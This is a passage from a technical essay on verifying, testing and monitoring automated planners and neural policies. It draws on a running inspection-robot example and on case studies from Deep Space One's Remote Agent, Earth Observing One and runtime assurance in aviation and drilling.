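Cesta and colleagues use *verification* for checking that a system meets its specification, and *validation* for checking that the model and requirements reflect what the experts know and want. By these definitions, VAL mostly does verification, despite its name. They write that if the model is wrong, plans can be correct according to it but "of no use in the real world".

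One way to validate a model is to generate plans and look for bad ones. The engineers who tested Deep Space One's Remote Agent checked hundreds of plans this way. This is slow, and finding no bad plans doesn't prove that there are none.

A model checker can search for a bad plan. Suppose the inspection robot has to extend an arm to photograph a valve and must fold it before driving. An engineer has the model checker look for any plan in which the robot drives with its arm out. If the model's "drive" action doesn't require a folded arm, the model checker returns a plan in which the robot drives to A, extends its arm and drives home. The engineer adds the missing precondition and searches again. If a complete search finds nothing, the model allows no plan in which the robot drives with its arm out.

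Large models are difficult to check because the number of states generally grows exponentially with the size of the model. Just 30 yes-or-no facts can give over a billion states. According to Cesta and colleagues, model checking can typically handle only models of moderate size. The search also depends on somebody thinking of the bad plan beforehand. No search of the robot's model will find an occupied dock, because the model has no state in which another robot is on the dock.

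The planning language can make such a state hard to add. Hoffmann and colleagues explain that one version of PDDL can describe events at known times, and that PDDL+ can describe events that follow from known conditions. Neither can express that another robot may or may not take the dock. They recommend borrowing languages from model checking, which describe each agent as a separate state machine with its own choices and probabilities. An engineer who modelled the second robot this way could search for runs in which it gets to the dock first. These languages have weaknesses, such as poorer support for a machine that is unsure of its current state.

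Domain experts are most likely to notice that a model has left something out, if they can read it. In *Evaluating PDDL for programming production cells* (2022), Mayr-Dorn, Egyed and colleagues tested the idea of building models from such experts' knowledge at ENGEL, an Austrian manufacturer of injection-moulding machines. The people who adapt these machines to new products know the production process in detail but usually can't program. In principle, they could state what each step requires and changes, and leave the rest to a planner. The researchers concluded that existing tools give too little support for testing a model, understanding it and judging the effects of a change. They took the engineer's role themselves, so real domain experts may have found it even harder.

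Their model shows the difficulties a reviewer would face. It records each product's stage of production as a number, where 3 means the robot has picked up the raw part and 8 means the product is finished. It also has no rule against two robots being in the same place. The researchers knew this and advised against adding a second robot. But an engineer who took over the file later might add one, and a validator would then approve a plan in which the two robots collide.

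It may be more realistic to ask experts to review the model's behaviour than its text. VAL can produce a report with a chart of when each action happens and graphs of quantities such as charge or volume. A plant electrician who has never seen PDDL could tell from such a graph that the modelled battery charges twice as fast as the real one.

### Checking a policy

A policy can lead to many sequences of events, and a check has to cover all of them. If the policy is a short rule, such as "inspect valve A only if at least 43 units are left", an engineer can do the arithmetic by hand. But a policy can also be a trained neural network, which contains no such rule to read.

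The most mature tools check one decision at a time. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) calls this method step-wise verification. An engineer defines a set of inputs *X* and a set of forbidden outputs *Y*, and a solver determines whether the network maps any input in *X* to an output in *Y*. For the robot, *X* could be all situations at the valve with less than 43 units, and *Y* the decision to inspect. If no such input exists, the network never starts an inspection that the robot might not have enough units for.

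However, step-wise verification doesn't check what happens after the decision. The robot breaks no rule by leaving the dock with 65 units, but if the drive out is slow, it may then have no safe action left.

*Predicate abstraction* can check whole runs. *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) showed how to apply it to neural policies. The method groups all states that have the same answers to a few yes-or-no questions, called predicates. It then works out which groups the policy can lead to from each group. If no path leads from the starting group to an unsafe one, the policy is safe in the model.

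Suppose the robot is at valve A with at least 38 units, just enough to drive home slowly with a reserve of 10, and an engineer wants to prove that it will keep that reserve. If the first predicate is "at least 30 units", the starting group includes a robot with 30, which could get home with only 2. This is a false alarm because the robot never starts with 30, so the method adds a finer predicate, "at least 38 units". The solver then checks whether the network ever selects an inspection that takes the robot from at least 38 units to below 38. Inspecting uses 5 units, so this can happen only if the robot inspects with fewer than 43. If it does so at 42, the alarm is real, because the robot could get home with only 9. If it never inspects with fewer than 43, the proof is complete.

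The solver only has to analyse the network for single steps between groups, not for a whole run. *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023) added the automatic refinement, and in its experiments this was the only approach that proved any policy safe. The other approaches tested included nuXmv, a leading general-purpose model checker.

Few machines can be guaranteed never to fail, so a limit on the probability of failure is often more useful. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) extends the method to decide whether the probability of an unsafe outcome stays below a chosen limit, and to calculate upper and lower bounds on that probability. Existing probabilistic model checkers were ineffective on the same problems.

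End-users can't easily run these checks themselves. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) points out that the original method needs access to the network's internals and a formal model of the task. It also needs people to supply the predicates, though the later refinement helps with this. A drilling contractor that buys a planner probably has neither that access nor a formal model, so the vendor or an outside auditor would have to run the checks.

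The networks are also small. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025), on planners that generate paths for vehicles, analyzes the reachable states for a network with 756 neurons. Networks in current commercial AI systems are many orders of magnitude larger. But the same paper shows why proof is useful. Sampling runs at random was an inefficient way to find rare but critical failures, and a learned safety filter often failed to keep the vehicle safe because its training had enforced the safety conditions only at sampled states.

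### What a proof covers

All of these methods establish that every run the model *M* allows has the property *φ*, which logicians write as *M* ⊨ *φ*. VAL checks the single run that a plan produces, while model checking and predicate abstraction cover many runs. As in Li and colleagues' implication, the result applies to the real machine only while the model's assumptions hold.

On the morning when scaffolding blocks the passage, the robot sets out with a plan that VAL has validated. The detour takes 20 minutes and leaves it at valve A with 25 units of charge. If the executive follows the plan, it starts the inspection, because the model only requires the robot to be at the valve. The robot then heads home with 20 units, and its battery runs out after ten minutes, halfway along the detour. Under the cautious policy, the robot skips the inspection but still runs out of charge after twelve and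 a half minutes.

A better model, such as one that allowed for detours of 20 minutes, could have helped, because it would rightly have rejected the trip on a single charge of 65 units. A more powerful solver would not have helped, because it would have used the same limit of 14 minutes a leg.

No proof can show that a model is adequate, because adequacy depends on how well the model matches the world. Engineers can still collect evidence of adequacy, most simply by comparing the model's predictions with logs. If the model predicts 45 units on arrival after a 10-minute drive and the log keeps showing 41, the robot uses about 2.4 units a minute rather than the 2 that the model assumes.

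Engineers can also attach a confidence level to a model that they build from data. *DARSY* (2026) presents a tool for doing this when nobody has described the system's behaviour in equations. The tool estimates a range for the probability of each change of state, then finds a policy that does well even under the least favourable values in those ranges. With probability at least 1 − *β*, all the estimated ranges are correct, and in that case the policy succeeds with probability at least *λ*. A user who is told that a system is "99% safe" should find out whether the figure refers to 1 − *β* or to *λ*, because a system with a small *β* and a low *λ* is well understood but may still fail often. As a sensible precaution, the tool also counts any run that leaves the region covered by the model as a failure.

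If 200 of the robot's logged drives all took between 10 and 14 minutes, and each drive is independent of the others, an engineer can be 95% confident that the chance of a drive outside that range is below about 1.5%. This holds only if the next drive resembles the logged ones, which it may not if scaffolding has gone up.

End-users can check the model's assumptions against knowledge of the day's site conditions that the developers don't have. A supervisor who can't read the domain model could still use a plain list of its assumptions: no leg takes more than 14 minutes, driving uses 2 units a minute, and the dock is free when the robot returns. At the start of a shift, the supervisor can compare that list with the day's work permits, see that contractors are booked for the passage to valve A, and keep the robot at its dock.

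## What does testing show when the situations cannot all be listed?

A proof about a domain model does not cover faults in the rest of the software or in the sensors that feed it. Testing can reveal such faults, but only in the situations that somebody tries. The tests of Remote Agent, the software that took control of NASA's Deep Space One spacecraft in May 1999, covered only a tiny fraction of the possible situations. *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* (Smith, Feather and Muscettola, 2000) puts the planner's possible inputs and outputs in the billions. Nobody would be able to check a plan before the spacecraft carried it out, so the mission's managers had to rely heavily on the tests when deciding whether to fly Remote Agent.

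### Choosing a few hundred cases

The planner could fail by finding no plan within its time limit or by producing a plan that broke a requirement. Smith and colleagues described its inputs with 20 parameters, such as the start time, the state of the camera and how long the spacecraft takes to turn, and chose a few values for each. They then used *all-pairs testing*, which selects test cases so that every pair of values from two different parameters appears together in at least one case.

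For the inspection robot, three parameters with two values each give eight combinations, but four cases cover every pair:

| Floor | Battery | Camera |
|---|---|---|
| wet | old | working |
| wet | new | failed |
| dry | old | failed |
| dry | new | working |

The saving grows quickly with the number of parameters. For *k* parameters with *v* values each, the number of cases is proportional to (*v*/2) log₂ *k*, so a few hundred cases are enough for 80 parameters. But all-pairs testing can miss a fault that needs three particular values at once. For example, the four cases above would miss a fault that occurs only with a wet floor, an old battery and a failed camera.

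An all-pairs case differs from normal operation in several ways, so when one fails, it is hard to tell why. Smith and colleagues therefore added a second set, in which each case changed one value in a scenario known to work. The all-pairs set had 126 cases and the second set had 119, and another 22 cases tested the planner's interfaces.

The team also needed a *test oracle*, a procedure that decides whether a result is correct. Because the domain model might be wrong, they wrote a separate, short list of requirements in formal logic, and spacecraft experts reviewed an English translation. A program then checked every plan against the list. Running the tests took about half a day of work per release, but updating them and working out why cases had failed took about four and a half weeks.

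The two main sets found 88% of the known bugs that led to a missing or incorrect plan, but only about half of those in the planner's interfaces and search engine. These figures leave out bugs that nobody found.

One bug that the test sets missed depended on three quantities: the engine's start-up time, the length of a turn and the time left before the next navigation pictures. The values chosen for the tests also left gaps. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues) reports that the tests assumed turns of at most 20 minutes, while real ones could take over an hour.

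Two months before the flight, the mission replaced the six-day scenario with a two-day one. This removed the slack between activities, and the planner began to run out of time on problems it should have solved. It was too late to redo the whole test suite, so the team concentrated on the times when the planner might have to replan. They identified 25 moments when the plan's structure would change and ran 88 tests around them, which exposed two more bugs. The planner would still fail at about 0.5% of possible start times, so the team prepared a procedure for that case.

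### A fault that 3,000 runs had missed

*Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) reports that the spacecraft team was less comfortable with the planner than with any other part of Remote Agent. To build the team's confidence, the developers ran an identical planner on the ground, which helped predict what the one on board would do.

On 17 May, the onboard planner produced a correct first plan but searched for it differently than in ground tests. The team later found that a file of asteroid targets on the spacecraft differed from the copy on the ground. Bernard and colleagues admit that the discrepancy made them uneasy, much like the critics of autonomy they had been trying to answer.

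The next morning, Remote Agent failed to turn off the ion engine. Two parts of the executive were running at the same time, and the code lacked a safeguard to stop them from interfering with each other. The result was a *deadlock*, with each part waiting for a signal from the other. The planner was not at fault. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999), from the NASA laboratory that managed the mission, quotes Muscettola saying the team had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing this bug.

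The spacecraft was in no danger, and operators stopped the experiment with about 70% of its objectives met. Telemetry showed that Remote Agent was still running but no longer executing its plan, and the team identified the cause that afternoon. In about ten hours overnight, they designed and tested a six-hour scenario for the remaining objectives and a patch for the bug. The managers accepted the scenario but rejected the patch because it had not been tested enough. Remote Agent therefore flew again that Friday with the bug unfixed, and met the rest of its objectives.

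Nayak and colleagues regard the quick approval as evidence of high confidence in Remote Agent, but they had built the software, and they report no measurement of anyone's confidence. The managers may have been confident mainly in their ability to stop it, since a single command could disable Remote Agent completely and the operators had just shown that they could end a run safely. The team thought a second deadlock was unlikely because of its experience on the ground, which had already proved unreliable, but it prepared a contingency procedure.

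Smith and colleagues report that the tests gave managers enough confidence to approve the planner, and that it showed no faults in flight. But they also report that they still had no objective measure of its reliability.

### Thirteen years on Earth Observing One

The planner CASPER had a much longer trial on NASA's satellite Earth Observing One. It scheduled observations and contacts with ground stations, and could add new observations when onboard software detected something such as a volcanic eruption. Cichy, Chien and colleagues (2004), in *Validating the Autonomous EO-1 Science Agent*, calculated that testing even two values per parameter would require over 68 billion test cases, each taking a few hours to run.

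CASPER's testers started from a baseline scenario of normal operations, with each test covering seven days. In a second set of tests, they drew values at random around the normal ones, so that about 95% fell within the acceptable range. They also shifted the distributions to favour extreme values, such as an image taking 60 seconds instead of the usual 8. In a third set, the simulator changed conditions while the plan was running, sometimes through events missing from CASPER's model. This is about as close as a simulation can get to testing unmodelled events, but somebody still has to decide what the simulator can change.

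Cichy and colleagues had little time, so they concentrated on safety. They could tolerate a missed observation but not a risk to the satellite. They wrote a separate monitor, without reference to CASPER's model, that checked the actual commands against the satellite's safety rules. A new version could fly only after completing a simulated year on desktop computers without an identified failure, then a month on more realistic boards and a week on the flight testbeds.

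The software made its first autonomous observation in January 2004. According to NASA's *Autonomous Sciencecraft and Sensorweb*, it operated the satellite until 2017, took over 67,000 images and issued about 3 million commands.

*Workshop on Verification and Validation of Model-Based Planning and Scheduling Systems* (Fox, Goldberg and colleagues, 2005) states that most errors in planning systems are in the domain models. *Safe Agents in Space* (Tran, Chien and colleagues, 2005) reports that modelling errors were also the most common type on the Earth Observing One satellite, and that testing missed many of them because the simulators were built on wrong assumptions about the satellite.

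In July 2004, for example, the software failed to start a scheduled transmission. The executive's model required the transmitter to have the correct voltage before it was switched on, but the real voltage readings were valid only once it was on. Every test had passed because the testbed had no transmitter and its simulated voltage was always at the "on" value. Operators had to send the images down manually.

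Another contact failed in January 2005 because operators had manually turned on the transmitter for an unscheduled contact. CASPER's model did not allow for switching on a transmitter that was already on, so the planner deleted the next contact from its schedule. Neither failure endangered the satellite, but both came from everyday operations, which the tests were supposed to cover best.

### Telling a bug from bad luck

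Engineers can also have a program search for situations in which a policy fails. This is particularly useful for neural networks, which have no rules to read. The program takes random walks from the starting state and runs the policy from the states it reaches.

But a failure does not always mean the policy is wrong. Steinmetz, Fišer and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging a Policy*, count a state as a bug only if some other policy would have done better from there. Suppose the inspection robot is at valve A with 40 units of charge. If the policy inspects the valve and the drive home is slow, the robot gets back with 7 units, below its reserve of 10. Driving straight home would have left at least 12, so this is a bug. If a detour has left the robot at the valve with 25 units and it needs 40 to get back, no policy can get it home, so this state is not a bug.

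The supervisor has a stranded robot in both cases, but the remedies differ. Retraining the policy can fix the bug. Dealing with the detour requires a bigger battery, or a rule against sending the robot out while contractors are working in the passage.

Showing that a better course existed can be as hard as planning itself, so Steinmetz and colleagues use bounds on how well any policy could do. There is definitely a bug if a search finds a plan that does better than the policy, and there is no bug if even an optimistic estimate is no better than what the policy achieved. Other cases remain undecided. The method found bugs effectively in a family of neural policies, and the search worked better when the random walks favoured new states or states where the policy performed poorly.

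Comparing a policy's results on related problems can confirm some bugs with less computation. If a policy gets the robot home with 40 units but fails with 50 from the same place, it must have a bug, because the actions that worked with 40 would also work with 50. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the general rule that a policy has a bug if it solves a problem but fails on a relaxed version of it. Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues automated such comparisons in *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (2023) and found bugs much faster than with search alone. Combining the comparisons with search was almost always best.

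*Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) applies similar ideas beyond classical planning. Its tool, AIProbe, separates an agent's own errors from tasks that even an ideal agent could not complete. Many tests still don't make this distinction. For example, the oracle in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) labels each run as a pass or a failure by a criterion such as a safety rule, so it would count the bug and the detour the same way.

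Oracles can also be wrong. *MANGO* (2026) generates them automatically for robot policies that act on camera images and written instructions. Over 2,814 runs, the generated oracles agreed with the benchmarks' own checks 91% of the time. They were less reliable at identifying the first step that went wrong, getting it right in 50% of the 336 failed runs that people inspected, and in 78% after the researchers corrected two functions in the simulator.

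These searches are good at finding bugs to fix, but the number of bugs they find is not a failure rate, because they target situations where the policy is weak. The machine may rarely or never encounter those situations.

### How many clean runs are enough?

To estimate a failure rate, testers need runs that resemble real use. Suppose each run fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* runs all succeed is

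(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*pn*).

This falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. After *n* clean runs, an engineer can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. This *rule of three* gives the earlier figure of 1.5% for 200 drives.

The table shows what the rule requires, and how long the inspection robot would need at one trip a night.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Time at one trip a night | Runs needed if one fails |
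|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10 months | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 8 years | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 82 years | 47,000 |

Real tests often fall far short of such numbers. The clean simulated year that Cichy and colleagues required amounts to 52 week-long tests. Even if those weeks had been a fair sample of real operations, they would only have shown that fewer than about 6% of weeks would have a failure. The Deep Space One team could run only ten tests in four weeks on one of the most realistic testbeds. At that rate, 30,000 runs would take about 230 years.

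A supervisor also needs to know what counts as a failure. Earth Observing One flew for about 4,700 days under its planner without being lost. Taken at face value, this record puts the daily chance of losing the satellite below about 1 in 1,600, though the satellite's own fault protection was partly responsible for its survival. The record is much weaker evidence about missed contacts, which did happen.

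### When the count misleads

The rule assumes that the software stays the same. Bernard and colleagues ran about 269 planner tests on each of six releases, about 1,600 in total. Only the last 269 tested the final version, so the bound would be 1.1% rather than 0.2%. In principle, any change to the code resets the count, because a repair can introduce a new fault. The earlier tests still provide some evidence if someone can show that the change is small and isolated.

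From January 1999, a board had to approve every change to Remote Agent. It rejected 18 of 66 requests, including 6 of the last 10. The board often preferred to fly with a known bug and avoid the conditions that triggered it, rather than change the software.

The runs must also be independent. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* fixes the starting state and all the randomness in each test, so repeating a test gives the same result. This makes failures easy to reproduce, but running a test a thousand times gives no more evidence of a low failure rate than running it once.

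Finally, the tests must be representative. Testers choose all-pairs cases to be as varied as possible, not representative, so even the 1.1% is not a valid estimate for the flight. The 3,000 clean runs on Earth would have put the chance of a deadlock below about 1 in 1,000 per run, yet one occurred within a day in space. If all 3,001 runs had been equally likely to deadlock, the chance of the only deadlock occurring during the flight would have been 1 in 3,001. Something about the flight, such as its timing or length, probably made the fault more likely.

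### Getting more out of each run

*Simulation* lets testers cover more situations. In six months, Cichy and colleagues simulated more than six years of operations, but only on computers unsuitable for testing the software's timing. A simulator can also repeat the modeller's mistakes, as happened with the satellite's transmitter. Both missions therefore ran most of their tests on fast, crude simulators and a few on realistic hardware. This works well if the crude simulators reproduce the faults that matter.

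*Importance sampling* makes rare conditions common in the simulator and then corrects for it. Suppose one trip in 1,000 meets a wet floor. Engineers simulate 10,000 trips, half of them on a wet floor, and see 50 failures, all on the wet floor. Wet floors were 500 times as common in the simulation as in reality, so each failure counts as 1/500. The estimated failure rate is

(50 × 1/500) / 10,000 = 1 in 100,000.

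Ordinary sampling would need about 100,000 trips to produce one failure. But the estimate depends on knowing how often the floor is wet. If it is wet on one trip in 100, the failure rate is ten times as high. The method also cannot correct for conditions that the simulator never produces, such as scaffolding.

*Bayesian* methods combine test results with what engineers believed beforehand. They might count experience with an earlier version as equivalent to 20,000 clean runs, so they need only 10,000 new ones to reach 30,000. This is reasonable if the new version behaves like the old one. Otherwise, most of the claimed evidence is only an assumption.

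Prior evidence can also concern whether a fault exists at all. Suppose an engineer thinks there is an even chance that the software has no deadlock, and that if it has one, it strikes once in 1,000 runs. After 3,000 clean runs, the probability that there is no deadlock is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.999³⁰⁰⁰) ≈ 95%.

A formal proof about the code could justify starting above 50%. But an engineer who had reasoned this way about Remote Agent would have been 95% sure, on the morning the experiment began, that it had no deadlock. The arithmetic would have been correct, but the assumption that a deadlock would show up once in 1,000 runs on the ground was wrong.

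## How is a running planner monitored and brought to a safe state?

Three thousand runs on Earth did not reveal Remote Agent's deadlock, but the operators could still stop the experiment safely when it happened in space. Much of a user's confidence has to come from protection like this, which works while the machine is running. It starts with *execution monitoring*, which detects trouble by comparing the observed state with what the rest of the plan needs.

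### Three grades of monitoring

The simplest monitor checks the preconditions of the next action just before it starts. When the scaffolding detour leaves the inspection robot at valve A with only 25 units of charge, the robot still passes this check because it is at the valve.

A better monitor checks whether the rest of the plan still reaches the goal. Fritz (2005), in *Execution Monitoring*, traces the method to PLANEX, which ran plans on the early mobile robot Shakey. It works back from the goal. If a set of facts *N* must hold after an action *a*, then the facts that must hold before it are

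pre(*a*) ∪ (*N* \ add(*a*)),

which are the action's own preconditions plus everything in *N* that the action does not bring about itself. The action must also not delete anything in *N*. Repeating this from the last action to the first gives a list of needs for every point in the plan.

Quantities work the same way. If the robot must have 10 units after a drive that uses 28, it must have 38 before it.

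| Point in the plan | Charge needed, 10-minute legs | Charge needed, 14-minute legs |
|---|---|---|
| Before leaving the dock | 55 | 71 |
| Before inspecting A | 35 | 43 |
| Before driving back | 30 | 38 |
| On return to the dock | 10 | 10 |

With 25 units at the valve, the robot does not meet even the requirement in the lenient column, so this monitor would raise an alarm where the simpler one would not.

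PLANEX searches the list backwards from the goal and resumes the plan at the latest point whose conditions are all met. This lets it skip steps that have become unnecessary and repeat steps that failed. Fritz points out that it may repeat a step forever if the model is wrong about what an action achieves. For example, if someone has left the cap on the camera, the robot will inspect, get no image and inspect again. Its battery requirement would end this after a few attempts, but a robot on mains power would have no such limit.

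The list also shows engineers which facts to watch. If the model requires the dock to be free for docking, "dock free" appears at every earlier point in the plan, so it makes sense to have the dock report its status by radio. The monitor will never check whether the dock is free if the model omits this requirement.

The third grade of monitoring checks for signs that the model is wrong, such as a leg still unfinished in its fifteenth minute, or a charge of 41 where the model predicts 45. Neither breaks a precondition, but either could mean that the list of needs is wrong too, because the monitor calculated it from the same model. It is hard to decide how big a deviation should count, because measurements nearly always differ a little from predictions, and most outside events have nothing to do with the plan. Fritz found in 2005 that researchers had paid very little attention to which discrepancies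 matter.

One newer approach sets the threshold statistically. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) describes warnings for test pilots flying aircraft with behaviour that engineers only partly understand. The researchers calibrate the warnings on simulated flights, so the calibration holds only to the extent that real flights resemble the simulated ones.

### Continue, repair, replan or stop

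The executive's response to an alarm depends on both the plan and the model, as four cases for the robot show.

| Observation | Does the rest of the plan work? | Does the model still hold? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drive out took 10.5 minutes instead of 10 | Yes | Yes | Continue |
| The camera is off on arrival | Only with an extra step | Yes | Repair |
| The supervisor wants valve B instead of A | No | Yes | Replan |
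| The drive out is in its fifteenth minute | Unknown | No | Go to a safe state |

*Repair* means changing part of the plan and keeping the rest. SIPE, a planner from the 1980s, had eight rules for repair and sent the result back through planning if gaps remained. According to Fritz, developers have usually favoured repair because they expect it to be faster than planning from scratch, and have ignored the quality of the repaired plan. Repair may also suit a supervisor who has already read the plan, because they need to read only the change.

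In the last row's case, replanning can make things worse. If the robot replans in front of the scaffolding with an unchanged model, the new plan may send it back into the passage, because the model doesn't include blocked passages. VAL would approve that plan for the same reason. Until someone corrects the model, the response should depend on as little of it as possible.

Replanning too often also causes problems. Suppose the robot is at valve A and its charge reading flickers between 42 and 44. A policy that inspects at 43 units or more could start the inspection, abandon it and start again, using charge each time. The robot would avoid this if its decision to go home were final. Every new plan also needs validating, and people lose track of a plan that changes every minute. Some planners, including the one on the Perseverance rover, reschedule in response to particular events.

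Replanning too late can strand the robot. If the way home takes as long as the way out, each minute of delay uses four units, two for driving on and two for coming back. A robot that turns round after 15 minutes gets home with 5 units left, but after 16.25 minutes it can no longer get home.

### Runtime assurance

*Runtime assurance* uses a simple, trusted monitor to supervise a complex planner. The planner controls the machine until the monitor detects that a switching rule applies and hands control to a simple, trusted fallback. Engineers then have to show only that the monitor switches in time and that the fallback works from wherever it takes over. They don't have to show that every plan is safe.

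For the robot, the fallback is to drive back to the dock, and the rule is to turn back when the charge falls to the worst-case cost of returning plus 10. On a slow outward leg, the robot has 65 − 2*t* units after *t* minutes, and returning at the same pace costs 2*t*. The rule applies when

65 − 2*t* = 2*t* + 10, so *t* = 13.75 minutes.

The valve is 14 minutes away, so the robot turns back 15 seconds before reaching it. If it went on to the valve, a slow drive home would leave it with 9 units. Turning back so close to the valve may still look absurd to a supervisor.

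Unlike the policies discussed earlier, the rule guarantees the reserve, because the monitor can interrupt a drive. The domain model treats a drive as a single action, so those policies could change the robot's course only at the dock or the valve. The monitor also preserves the reserve when scaffolding forces a detour, provided that it uses the time the robot has been driving to calculate the energy needed to return. After 13.75 minutes on the detour, the robot turns round and gets home with 10 units, although nobody who wrote the rule had thought of scaffolding.

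Allowing for longer drives makes the robot miss more inspections. If engineers assume that a leg can take up to *B* minutes, the robot needs 15 + 2*B* units to start inspecting, instead of 43. After an outward drive of *d* minutes it has 65 − 2*d* units left, so it can inspect only if *d* ≤ 25 − *B*. The last column of the table assumes that real drives are spread evenly between 10 and 14 minutes.

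| Assumed longest leg | Longest drive out that allows an inspection | Trips with an inspection |
|---|---|---|
| 13 min | 12 min | 50% |
| 14 min | 11 min | 25% |
| 15 min | 10 min | almost none |
| 20 min | none | none |

The 13-minute bound is unsafe because a 12-minute drive out, an inspection and a 14-minute drive home leave only 8 units. But adding even one minute to the correct bound for safety would make the robot miss almost every inspection. A 20-minute bound would cover the detour, but the robot would then turn back after about nine minutes even on its fastest day. A supervisor whose robot keeps returning without a picture will be tempted to switch the monitor off. A slightly bigger battery would be a better solution, because 71 units cover two slow legs, the inspection and the reserve.

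### The aviation standard

Aviation has a standard for this arrangement, published by the standards body ASTM. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), describes an input manager, a safety monitor, a switch and a recovery function. The monitor disengages the complex function if that function is "not operating correctly, or is driving the system to an unsafe state". Slides from NASA trace the standard to the agency's work on small drones, which interested the US aviation regulator, the FAA. ASTM published the first version in October 2017.

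The standard offers this architecture as an alternative to assuring the complex function at design time. Developers can use software whose source code they cannot obtain, and can upgrade the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval. When a planner changes, the count of clean test runs may have to restart, but evidence about the monitor and fallback still holds if they have not changed. The monitor and fallback must, however, meet the level of assurance that the safety assessment requires. The standard also warns that the architecture may not suit some uses.

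The monitor is also software, so it can contain bugs. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes monitors on drones at NASA's Langley Research Center that warned of dangerous mode changes, such as switching to autopilot without a GPS signal. The team proved that the generated code was correct, and used randomised tests and measurements to show that the monitors would not crash and would use limited time and memory. Such proofs are practical because a monitor is much smaller than a planner. They do not show that the list of dangerous mode changes is complete.

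### What trials have measured

The F-16 fighter's automatic ground collision avoidance system has one of the clearest service records. It predicts when the aircraft will hit the ground, then rolls the wings level and pulls up. *Human Factors and safety in automated and remote operations in oil and gas* (Johnsen and Winge, 2023) cites a 2017 paper that credits the system with preventing four disasters. The system supervises a human pilot rather than a planner, but the arrangement is the same.

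In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested Guardrails, a more gradual software system, on a modified F-16. Guardrails simulates a backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's current state and finds the smallest margin to any limit along the way. For the inspection robot, the manoeuvre would be the drive home, and the smallest margin would be the charge above 10 on arrival. That margin is 55 − 4*t*, which reaches zero at 13.75 minutes. The robot's rule switches at that point, whereas Guardrails blends the pilot's commands with the backup manoeuvre, giving the backup more weight as the margin shrinks.

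In 14 test scenarios over five flights, a pilot tried to break limits on altitude, airspace and acceleration. Guardrails kept the aircraft inside its altitude and airspace limits, but the acceleration exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the model of the aircraft's actuators was too simple. Guardrails also intervened earlier than necessary near the lowest permitted altitude. During some tests, the aircraft lost speed rapidly, and Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on its angle to prevent that. A monitor like this enforces only the limits it is given. Even if the tests were representative, 14 runs without a violation would only show that the failure rate is below about 20%.

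In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) tested monitors on wrong choices of goal or route, which neither trial had included. They inserted faults into a simulated car's high-level commands so that it skipped a required checkpoint, entered a forbidden area or wasted its budget, and ran each monitor 108 times.

| Monitor | Faults detected | Missions completed |
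|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 44% |
| Driving safety only (three versions) | 0% | 40–48% |
| Mission rules, current state only | 41% | 44% |
| Driving safety and mission rules, looking ahead | 59% | 73% |

The monitor in the third row detected many of the faults, but too late to save any more missions. A user who hears that a monitor "detects 41% of faults" should ask how many of those detections leave time to act.

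The version that looked only one step ahead triggered the fallback about three times as often as the one that looked four steps ahead, and it completed fewer missions. But on runs without planted faults, the four-step version rejected 8% of the commands that would have been fine.

In all 30 runs where the best monitor failed, the fallback had started, but keeping the car in its lane and slowing it down was not enough. Twenty-one of these failures happened in dense traffic. Tsai and Hariri conclude that better recovery matters more than better detection for the remaining failures. They chose the faults themselves and gave the monitor the rules that those faults broke, so the 73% cannot be used to predict results for events that nobody foresaw.

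### Safe Mode Management in drilling

According to *Autonomous Decision-Making While Drilling* (Cayeux, Daireaux and colleagues, 2021), the last fallback on a drilling rig is the driller, whose awareness of the situation is "highly decreased" while software is in control. If the software just switches itself off, the driller has to take over a problem without understanding it. Abruptly shutting down the operation is no better, because pipe that stands still in a well can get stuck.

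The Norwegian research institute NORCE, where Cayeux and colleagues work, has developed *Safe Mode Management* for this situation. The system puts the rig into a temporary safe state instead of shutting down or leaving everything to the driller. D-WIS is an industry group that is standardising the connections between rigs and drilling software. Its *Drilling Process Protection* specifies that this should happen when an automated function fails or the rig loses its connection to outside software. The state must be safe for the current operation and last "at least a few tens of" seconds.

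Safe mode comes after other protections have failed. In the drilling system that Cayeux and colleagues describe, if the pipe becomes unusually hard to lift, the rig first lowers it to keep it from getting stuck. The rig then tries to clean the hole by moving the pipe up and down while pumping and rotating. If that works, drilling resumes. If the load on the hook stays erratic or too high, the rig goes into safe mode. One module tracks what the rig is doing, and another chooses the actions that are safe in that context.

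In a 2026 article that Havtil summarises, Rodica Mihai and her co-authors at NORCE argue that the driller also needs to see what the software is doing and how uncertain its data are. They support this with three "what if" scenarios, including one in which software makes decisions from uncertain data and the driller lacks the insight to intervene in time. Such scenarios can help find weaknesses in a design, but they are not tests.

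In other tests of NORCE's drilling software, Cayeux and colleagues ran scenarios on a virtual rig, where the software drilled aggressively in good conditions and more cautiously as conditions worsened. DigiWells (2025), a research programme that includes NORCE, reports that NORCE also drilled 500 metres autonomously on a full-scale rig. Both tests show that the software can drill, but neither measured whether a driller took over more successfully from safe mode than from an ordinary shutdown. No published trial seems to have measured this. NORCE's *Innovation Program and Spin off-projects* lists human factors, and how best to inform users, among the problems still to be solved.

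### How well do people take over?

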